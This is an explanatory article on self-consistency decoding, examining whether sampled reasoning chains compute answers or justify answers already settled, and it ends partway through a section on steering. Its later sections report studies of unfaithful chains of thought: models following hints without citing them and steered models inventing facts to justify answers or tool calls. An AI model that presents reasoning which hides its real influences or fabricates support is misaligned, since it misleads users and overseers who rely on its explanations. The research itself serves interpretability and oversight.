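# Self-consistency decoding: do sampled reasoning chains compute an answer or stabilise one already settled?

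## How self-consistency works

Self-consistency is a method for getting more accurate answers from a language model. The model answers the same question many times, writing out new reasoning each time, and the method returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and found that it was more accurate than a single attempt on arithmetic and commonsense tests. It needs more computing time, but no extra training or second model to judge the attempts. It is less clear why it works. The written reasoning may produce the answer, or the answer may be settled before the model writes any reasoning, in which case the vote only cancels random errors.

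### Tokens, greedy decoding and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) that models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because tokens hide the spelling inside them.

To write, the model scores every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks one token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

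The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss the most probable text because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it maximises only the probability of the next token. Suppose a text can open with token A (probability 0.55) or token B (0.45), and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding opens with A and produces a text with probability 0.275, although the best text that opens with B has probability 0.405.

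Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides every score z by T before converting the scores:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-service system with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

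| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make lower-ranked tokens more likely to be drawn. Each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model scores next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the passage. On a hosted service, the probabilities themselves can also shift slightly between runs, depending on which requests the hardware processes together and the precision of its arithmetic.

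A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues proposed prompting models to write such chains. For example, suppose a car park holds three cars and two more arrive. A model prompted this way and asked how many cars are there now writes that there were three, that two came, and that 3 + 2 = 5, then gives its answer. The model bases its answer tokens on text that includes the chain, so the chain could influence them.

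### Sampling and voting

Self-consistency replaces the one greedy chain with many sampled ones.

1. Prompt the model for a chain. Wang and colleagues put eight hand-written worked examples in front of each arithmetic question. A bare instruction to think step by step also works.
2. Sample m outputs independently, each from the same prompt. In the main experiments m was 40 and the temperature 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
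3. Extract the final answer aᵢ from each output i. For arithmetic, the program took the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Return the answer a that matches the most outputs:

returned answer = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), for i from 1 to m

Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when output i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. This is the majority answer, even when it has fewer than half of the votes. Agreement is the share of chains that end in the majority answer.

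The slides Wang and colleagues used to present the method include a problem about eggs. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each; how much does she make a day? The greedy chain correctly adds up the eggs she uses, 3 + 4 = 7, but then multiplies those 7 eggs by $2, instead of the eggs left over, and gets $14. Of three sampled chains, one computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left and gets $18. Another repeats the greedy chain's mistake and gets $14. The third subtracts in two steps, from 16 to 13 and from 13 to 9, and gets $18. The vote is two to one for $18, the correct answer, so the agreement is two thirds.

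The two correct chains reached the same number by slightly different steps. Wang and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect chains tend to reach many different ones.

### The chain as a hidden variable

Voting keeps the answers and throws the chains away. In statistical terms the chain is a hidden variable, something that sits between question and answer and drops out of the final result. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, write the relation as a sum, which in the notation of question q, chain r and answer a becomes

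p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | r, q)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes chain r when given the question. The second is the probability that it then gives answer a. Adding up the products over every possible chain gives the total probability of answer a, and the totals for all possible answers make up the answer distribution.

Suppose the egg problem had only three possible chains. One has probability 0.4 and always leads to $14; the other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to $18. The most probable chain gives $14, but the most probable answer is $18, with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

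No one can compute the sum exactly because the number of possible chains is astronomical. Dohan and colleagues describe two ways to approximate it. The older method finds a single high-probability chain and uses it in place of all the others, which in the example would yield $14. Self-consistency samples chains at random and counts how many reach each answer. A chain with twice the probability turns up about twice as often, so a plain count already weights the chains as the equation requires. When Wang and colleagues also multiplied each vote by the raw probability of its output, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 59.9%.

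The distribution depends on both the model and the sampling settings. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) includes the temperature in its formula for the distribution. Temperature matters in the egg problem because, close to zero, every sample would repeat the greedy chain and every vote would go to $14.

It also differs from the distribution a model produces when it must answer without reasoning. The answer a model gives under that restriction is its no-chain answer. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same sum to models that think at length before replying, and they distinguish it from the probability of each answer without thinking.

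### Where the vote settles

With more samples, the vote becomes more likely to return the answer with the largest share in the distribution. If two answers have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a single sample gives the leading answer 60% of the time. A vote of 5 samples returns it about 68% of the time, a vote of 41 about 90% and a vote of 101 about 98%.

Dufour and colleagues prove the general result. Let n be the number of possible answers and γ the gap between the two largest shares. The vote then returns the leading answer with probability at least

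1 − (n − 1) · exp(−mγ² / 2)

The proof compares the leader with one rival at a time. Each sample adds one to the leader's margin, subtracts one or leaves it unchanged, and on average it adds at least γ. The expected margin therefore grows in proportion to m, while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of m. The bound is conservative. For shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and 41 votes, it guarantees the leader only a 56% chance of winning, while the true chance is 90%.

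*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.02 requires about a hundred times as many samples as a gap of 0.2.

The proof doesn't depend on whether the most probable answer is correct. If the answer with share 0.6 is wrong, a vote of 41 samples returns the right one only about 10% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample. A confident vote "certifies agreement with the generator's mode", meaning the model's most probable answer (*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, 2026).

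The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that the samples are independent, which holds when every chain starts from the same prompt with fresh random draws and no chain has access to another. Independent chains can still share errors, because they all come from one model, and a misreading that the question's wording makes likely can recur in most of them. The effect of such an error is already reflected in each answer's share of the samples.

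The final answers must also be comparable. Suppose 35% of chains end in "1/2", 25% in "0.5" and 40% in "2". A program that compares strings returns 2, while one that recognises equal numbers returns a half, with 60% of the chains. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) analyses this grouping mathematically and shows that it can raise a correct answer's share above one half when no single wording has a majority. Essays and open-ended advice have no obvious grouping, so Wang and colleagues limit the method to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they suggest that a good measure of whether two texts agree could extend it.

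Finally, one answer must have a larger share than every other. If two answers tie for the largest share, γ is zero and the vote does not converge on either, however many samples are drawn.

### What "predetermined" can mean

The hidden-variable equation holds, and the vote converges, however the model arrives at its answer. A 60 to 40 split for $18 could arise because the chains do the arithmetic and get it right more often than wrong, in which case the vote pools the results of many calculations. It could also arise because the answer was fixed at $18 before the chains began and random token draws led two chains in five to a different answer, in which case the vote stabilises an answer already settled. Both may happen, depending on the task and the model. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from the vote count alone. Other evidence might help, but which evidence is relevant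 depends on what they mean by a "predetermined" answer, a term that covers at least three different findings.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the coming answer can be read from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, before the chain begins. They applied a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, at the colon after "Let's think step by step". A successful probe shows that information about the answer is present, but does not establish that the model has settled on that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in the middle of its chains, just before it named a candidate that it would go on to reject. A probe trained to identify the candidate about to appear was right 97% of the time, while one trained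 to identify the eventual answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. A probe can thus detect the next word and appear to have found a decision. However, in a different model, with another task and another kind of probe, the eventual answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate.

Researchers also call an answer predetermined when the model gets it right without a chain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output format restrictions to block any reasoning before the answer. Such a result proves that the model can answer correctly without a chain, but not whether it reaches the answer the same way when it does write one.

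In the most demanding sense, an answer is already settled if the content of the chain makes no difference to it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term post-hoc reasoning for a chain that the model produces after its conclusion is already guaranteed. They note that a chain can come before an answer without causing it. To test for this, they cut chains short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. How much answers depended on the chain did not match how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service examination, chains raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet only one of the study's eight tasks, a set of algebra problems, had answers that depended more on the chain.

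All three senses can be compared on a task that Cox and colleagues call Anachronisms, in which the model decides whether a statement about history contains something out of its time. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.999 at distinguishing the model's upcoming answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 87.4% without a chain and 87.8% with one. By both measures, the answer was settled before the chain began. But when the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and swapped in a chain that argued for the opposite answer, more than half of the answers flipped.

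## The case that sampled chains compute the answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. On a question that needs more steps than this allows, it can write down intermediate results and use them to produce later tokens. If models use their chains this way, each sampled chain is a fresh attempt to work out the answer, and self-consistency pools the results of many attempts.

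Zhou (2025), one of the inventors of self-consistency, cites a theorem in support of this idea in the Stanford lecture *LLM Reasoning*. According to the theorem, a constant-size transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, as long as it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to T. To answer directly, it would need far more layers, and it still could not solve some problems. The theorem concerns what a chain makes possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models use their chains this way.

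### Many routes, one answer

The case for voting also relies on the hypothesis that correct chains agree with each other more than incorrect ones do. An arithmetic problem often has several routes to its one right answer, but a mistake can happen at any step, and different mistakes tend to give different numbers. In Zhou's lecture, one chain for the egg problem writes the correct expression, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but evaluates it as $26 instead of $18, so its vote doesn't add to the count for the other wrong answer, $14.

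Correct chains therefore don't need to be in the majority. *Slim-SC* (2025) states that the right answer only has to be more probable than each individual wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If its other answers are spread evenly over ten wrong values, at 7% each, then about 12 of 40 chains will give the right answer and about three will give each wrong one. But if 40% of the chains make the same mistake, that wrong answer will get about 16 votes and will usually win.

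Researchers have to measure how far errors scatter. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that wrong answers matched each other more often when a model's reasoning mode was on than when it was off.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B, PaLM-540B and two versions of GPT-3. (The number in each of the first three names is the model's size in billions of parameters.) They averaged the accuracy of a 40-chain vote over ten runs and compared it with the accuracy of a single greedy chain from the same prompt. Each cell in the table gives the greedy chain's accuracy, then the vote's, in per cent.

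| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | AQuA | ARC-challenge | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 10.7 → 15.0 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 42.9 → 49.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 55.1 → 59.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 59.5 → 82.7 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 43.1 → 53.7 | 7.8 → 10.0 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 96.2 → 100.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 83.6 → 87.5 | 70.4 → 73.4 |
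| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 85.2 → 88.7 | 65.8 → 70.8 |

MultiArith, like GSM8K, is a set of arithmetic word problems. AQuA has mathematics problems with five answer options, and ARC-challenge has multiple-choice science questions. In the final task, the model joins the last letters of four words after seeing worked examples with only two words ("Elon Musk" gives "nk").

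Accuracy rose with the number of chains, and five or ten chains usually gave most of the gain. More recent models have less to gain. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports a rise from 98% to 99.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

Voting didn't help where the model lacked the skill altogether. UL2-20B could not do the last-letters task with one chain or with a vote over 40, because its chains almost never reached the right answer. When asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, the same model scored 50.4% with one chain and 50.5% with the vote, about what guessing would give.

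### Where the gain comes from

Wang and colleagues also varied how they produced the answers that went into the vote. On GSM8K, a single greedy chain from LaMDA-137B was right 17.1% of the time. A vote over 40 greedy chains, each produced with the prompt's worked examples in a different order, was right 19.2% of the time. A vote over 40 chains sampled from a single prompt was right 27.7% of the time. Both votes used 40 chains, so the number of chains cannot explain the difference.

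The same researchers extended this comparison in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), using PaLM-540B. They varied the prompt in two ways, by reordering the worked examples and by replacing their explanations with ones the model had written, and tried greedy and sampled chains with each. In both cases, sampling raised accuracy on GSM8K from just under 60% to about 75%. Sampling with a fixed prompt achieved 74.4%, so varying the prompt as well added almost nothing.

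With the same number of chains sampled from GPT-3, choosing the most common answer also improved accuracy much more than choosing the answer from the most probable chain. Not every source of variety helped. A vote between the greedy answers of PaLM-540B and the weaker LaMDA-137B scored 36.9% on GSM8K, well below PaLM-540B alone.

Two other comparisons give weaker support for the same conclusion. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, where greedy decoding keeps one, and the texts it produces tend to be similar. When UL2-20B used beam search to produce ten texts for each AQuA question, the most probable text was right 16.1% of the time, a vote among all ten was right 21.2% of the time, and a vote among ten sampled chains was right 25.3% of the time. However, AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. On MultiArith, where guessing doesn't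 help, the three scores were 11.3%, 11.4% and 12.3%.

The researchers also had LaMDA-137B write chains that contained only equations, such as "3 + 2 = 5". Voting then raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 5.0% to 6.5%. They attribute the small gain to the shorter chains, which have fewer points at which to diverge. The reason could equally be that a model with 5% accuracy rarely produces the right answer more often than any other. The greedy score fell from 17.1% with full sentences to 5.0% with equations, which may matter more here because it suggests that the words around the equations helped the model find the right equations.

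By contrast, the numbers in the worked examples mattered little. Replacing them with random ones, so that an example might contain "7 + 6 = 5", lowered the greedy score only to 14.9%, and the vote still reached 23.4%. The examples apparently taught the model to write a chain, and it then worked with the numbers in the new question.

### When one chain hurts and a vote helps

If the answer were settled before the chain, and sampling only added noise, the best a vote could do is restore the answer the model would have given directly. The two papers by Wang and colleagues allow a comparison for PaLM-540B, again in per cent:

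| Task | Direct answer | One greedy chain | Vote of 40 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 17.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| ANLI-R1 (does one text follow from another?) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| e-SNLI (same task) | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE (same task) | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 84.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| SST-2 (is a sentence positive or negative?) | 94.6 | 87.8 | 91.1 |

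On GSM8K, the vote was right and the direct answer wrong for more than half of the questions. On the next three tasks, a single chain was less accurate than a direct answer, but the vote was more accurate than either. On ANLI-R1, the vote beat direct answers by more than nine points, which is hard to explain if the chains only added noise.

QQP and SST-2 do fit that explanation. On both, a single chain lowered accuracy and the vote recovered part of the loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that similar questions and answers were common in the training data, so the model could rely on memory and gained nothing from writing out its reasoning.

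The comparison is flawed because the prompts also differed. The worked examples included explanations only in the prompts for chains. Some of the improvement could come from those explanations, even if the model's own chain contributed nothing.

### The argument from direct answers

Another argument compares the vote with greedy decoding, using only one prompt. Zhou raises it by asking the students whether it would still make sense to sample several times and choose the most common answer if a model answered directly, without intermediate steps.

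Suppose the answer is a single token, and the model gives 14 a probability of 0.5, 18 a probability of 0.3 and 26 a probability of 0.2. Changing the temperature widens or narrows the gaps but keeps the order, because it divides every score by the same positive number. Sampling from only the top few tokens also keeps their order. Dufour and colleagues prove that a large vote returns the leading answer, which here is 14. Greedy decoding would have returned 14 with a single sample.

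Now put a chain before the answer. Suppose the same answer, a₀, were the most probable next token whichever chain r the model had written. Then for any rival answer a, p(a₀ | r, q) would be larger than p(a | r, q) for every chain. Multiplying by the probability of each chain and adding up keeps the inequality:

Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a₀ | r, q) > Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | r, q)

So a₀ would have the largest share of the answer distribution, and a large vote would return it. Greedy decoding would return it too, since the greedy chain is one of the possible chains. A large vote can therefore beat greedy decoding only if different chains lead to different answers.

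For example, in the egg problem with only three possible chains, greedy decoding returns $14 if it writes the most probable chain, while a vote over many sampled chains returns $18.

Another model might write the same three chains, with the same probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but ignore them. After each chain, it gives $14 with probability 0.6 and $18 with probability 0.4. The overall share of $14 is therefore 0.6, and both the vote and greedy decoding return $14. The votes split 60 to 40 for both models, but the winning answer differs from the greedy answer only for the model that uses its chains.

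The argument applies well to AQuA because its answers are single letters. Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy there by 12.5 points, so the vote and the greedy chain must have disagreed on at least an eighth of the questions. A vote over 40 samples can miss the most likely answer by chance, but accuracy rose with more samples, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreements. On many of these questions, the letter depended on the text before it.

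### Answers of several tokens

The first step of the argument weakens when an answer takes more than one token. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit, without a chain. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. After a 1, the next digit is 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After a 2, it is 0 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1. Greedy decoding writes 14, which has a probability of 0.24, but the most probable answer is 20, at 0.36. A vote at temperature 1 would return 20, so it could beat greedy decoding without any reasoning. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.33 for 14 and 0.30 for 20, so the vote would return 14, as greedy decoding does.

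An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Models received GSM8K questions with no worked examples and no request for reasoning, and mostly answered directly. Voting over ten samples raised accuracy from 9.9% to 12.9% for Mistral-7B and from 34.8% to 40.6% for PaLM-2 Large. These gains are small compared with most of those in the original experiments, though the models and numbers of samples differ. The gains probably overstate the effect of multi-token answers, because some samples may have contained unprompted reasoning chains.

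One of their questions shows why voting over direct answers helps so little. Kylar wants 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The researchers forced PaLM-2 Large to begin with different first tokens and continued greedily from each. Four of the five continuations they print give $60 with little or no working, so a vote among the five would return $60. In the fifth, the model works through the price of the glasses and the discount and gets the correct answer, $64.

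### Different text is not always reasoning

Even for one-token answers, the argument only shows that the answer depends on the tokens sampled earlier, which need not be a calculation. Suppose a model usually opens its reply with "She makes" and then continues with $14 more often than $18, but always continues with $18 when it opens with "It comes to". As with the three egg chains, the probabilities could be 0.4 for "She makes $14", 0.3 for "She makes $18" and 0.3 for "It comes to $18". No reply contains any arithmetic, but greedy decoding returns $14 and a large vote returns $18, because the vote counts both wordings of $18 together.

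Wang and colleagues print several of PaLM-540B's chains for the question of whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The greedy chain wrongly answers yes in its first sentence and repeats that answer at the end. One sampled chain correctly answers no, stating only that the largest is Albany, New York. Another compares the two cities' populations and also correctly answers no, though the researchers note that its population figures are not exactly right.

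A correct answer can also follow a chain with a missing step. Asked how many ways there are to choose two oranges from ten, LaMDA-137B wrote in one chain that the number was "10C2", the standard notation for this count, and then picked option (a), 45, without writing out the calculation. The chain may have helped by identifying the formula, but the model either did the last step internally or guessed from the options.

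If voting selected for good reasoning, it should also help when chains vote on whole arguments instead of final answers. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) tested this on 100 five-step logic problems about invented categories. For each problem, the researchers sampled 40 chains, grouped those that made the same proof, and chose the proof with the highest total score, based on the probability of its chains. The chosen proof was valid 56% of the time, compared with 54.5% for greedy decoding, a difference that could be due to chance. In the failures the researchers inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one.

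In other cases the chain contains a result that the answer depends on. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large whether various celebrities were born in an even or an odd year. Its greedy replies usually gave the answer immediately and were right 57% of the time, little better than chance. For Nicolas Cage, the greedy reply was "odd", which is wrong, but two alternative replies first gave the year, 1964, and then the correct answer, "even". The researchers generated ten replies to each question and chose the one with the highest model confidence in its answer. This method tended to favour replies with a chain, and it raised accuracy to 95%. The model could evidently produce most of the birth years, but it often got the parity right only after writing the year down.

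## The case that the answer is settled before the chain

Some questions can be answered without step-by-step reasoning. One sentence in the Anachronisms task, for example, describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model that has to reason step by step about this sentence may write a chain that supports an answer it already has. Cox and colleagues call this a pre-committed answer, and they expect it because a model with limited computing time gains little from recomputing an answer in which it is already confident. If the model makes a mistake halfway through a chain, it may even do better to ignore the chain and return to its original answer.

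If this view is right, most of 40 sampled chains justify an answer the model had already settled on, and a few reach a different one because tokens are sampled randomly. Voting would remove this random variation and keep the settled answer, whether or not it is correct. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) makes the same point about models that check mathematical solutions: voting helps a model that has learned the right rule but sometimes misapplies it, but reinforces a wrong rule that the model applies every time.

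### Reasons that chains leave out

Early evidence for this view came from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that the wording of a prompt can bias a model towards an answer without the model mentioning the bias in its chain. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the method in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They gave the model hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with a random option in place of X, and looked for cases where the model switched to X without giving the hint as its reason.

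Such an omission makes the chain an incomplete explanation, but it doesn't show when the model settled on X. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by stopping the chain after each step and measuring the probability of the final answer. In some models trained to imitate a stronger model's chains, the probability of X often rose during chains that never cited the hint, so those chains apparently helped to produce the biased answer. In models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, the probability of X was high throughout, even when the chain openly cited the hint. Whether a chain cites the hint therefore doesn't show whether the chain influenced the answer.

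The same researchers compared the answer a model would give immediately with its answer after a chain, mostly on tasks where chains were known to help little. Instruction-tuned models, which get no special training in long reasoning, changed their answer only 25% of the time. The other 75% of cases are consistent with the answer being settled before the chain, but also with the model considering alternatives in the chain and returning to its first answer.

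Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for biases that models have without artificial hints. They gave 15 models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of questions with opposite answers. One pair was "Is the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro?" and the same question with the places swapped. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question 200 times. It said no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the reversed one, so a majority vote would return no to both. Its chains compared latitudes for the first question, but many of those for the reversed one argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

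The researchers flagged a pair of questions when the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its answers to the one it got wrong more often leaned the same way as its answers to that type of question in general. Out of 4,834 pairs, they flagged 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Random token sampling is unlikely to be the cause, because GPT-4o-mini's rate was almost the same at temperature 0.3 (13.1%) as at temperature 1 (12.7%).

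Another possible cause is that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons correctly from wrong facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently dated the film *Taal* to 1999, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* to before or after 1999 depending on the question. In line with these dates, it answered yes 25 times out of 25 when asked whether *Taal* came out later, and 23 times out of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* did. When the researchers asked only for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model either answered that it did not know or gave years from 1987 to 2014. It may have produced dates to support a yes that was already settled, or the wording of the question may have prompted the dates.

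Memory can't explain all of the flagged pairs. In a median of 18% of them, the model kept its facts the same and changed only its argument, as Gemini did with the river. In about half, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to predict, before any reasoning, how often the model says yes to each type of question. The probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation on question types it wasn't trained on. This is evidence that the bias exists before the chain, though the probe predicted a general tendency and not the answer to any one question.

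### Reading the answer before the chain

Cox and colleagues did try to predict individual answers. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes-or-no tasks. Anachronisms has questions like the one about the iPhone. In Social Chemistry, the model judges whether an action is acceptable, and in Sports Understanding, whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In Logical Deduction, it reads clues about the order of some objects and judges whether a statement about them is true.

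Each prompt contained four worked examples. The researchers recorded the activations at its final colon, just before the chain, and the model then wrote its chain and answer at temperature 0.7. With 500 training questions for each task, they averaged the activations that came before a yes, μ(yes), and those that came before a no, μ(no). The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

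The probe's score for each of 500 new questions was the cosine similarity between w and the activations x at the colon, a measure of how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A high score predicts a yes answer.

The researchers report the probe's success as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model went on to answer yes than to a random question it went on to answer no. Guessing gives 0.5.

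| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly from activations that came before the random draws. The draws must therefore rarely have affected the answer, so voting would have had little noise to remove on these two tasks.

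Cox and colleagues say the probes scored low on Logical Deduction because the models work out those answers during the chain. Chains did raise accuracy there, by an average of 9.7 percentage points across the five models, compared with 1.2 on Anachronisms and a slight loss on Social Chemistry. But they raised accuracy almost as much, by 9.4 points, on Sports Understanding, where the probes did far better.

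*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar signal in models from three families, where the activations just after each option encode an estimate of how correct that option is before reasoning begins.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied an action instead of an answer. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The two main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, reason at length before they act, but a probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions. It agreed more than 80% of the time with a second probe at the end of the reasoning, which was almost always right about what the model did.

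Tool decisions may be unusually easy to predict from the prompt. Some prompts in the tests listed no tools or only irrelevant ones, so a probe could do well by detecting whether any tool fits the request, even if the model had not yet decided.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or a tag that labelled one option as correct. They called the reasoning motivated if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and another answer without it. Leaving out chains that mentioned the hint, they trained probes to predict, before the chain began, whether the reasoning would be motivated. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the kind of hint.

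This is far below the near-perfect scores that Cox and colleagues reported. But even with the full chain to read, GPT-5-nano told motivated answers from those that would have matched the hint anyway only about as well as the probes did before the chain began. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether the activations they read cause the model to follow the hint.

### Pushing the answer the other way

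Cox and colleagues used steering to test for cause and effect. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a multiple of w to its activations as it wrote, and checked whether the answer flipped. Adding w pushes the answer towards yes, and subtracting it pushes the answer towards no. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

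Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing in random directions for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes had less effect on them. In the other models, strong random pushes tended to flip about half of the answers, as happens when a model's answers to yes-or-no questions become random.

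Steering also changed the chains. One model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other chains the facts stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

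Cox and colleagues use these two patterns to answer two objections. The first is that strong steering might have damaged the model's reasoning, but a damaged model would be unlikely to produce exactly the false fact its conclusion needs. The second is that steering might have changed the chain, which then changed the answer. In the limes case, however, the answer changed even though the chain still supported the original one.

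The first reply covers only some of the chains. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, GPT-5-mini classified 47 chains as having false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 as having true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both faults. More than half of the sample therefore looks like damaged reasoning, and the share with both faults grew as the researchers steered harder.

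Esakkiraja and colleagues steered decisions about tools in a similar way. At the strongest setting, this flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. A control direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in the reasoning. On one test, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool it would not otherwise have called. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

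### Where steering acts

Both groups took their steering direction from activations before the chain, but they didn't apply it only there. Cox and colleagues added it at every token after the prompt, so it changed the activations throughout the chain and the answer, but not at the colon where the probe had read the answer.

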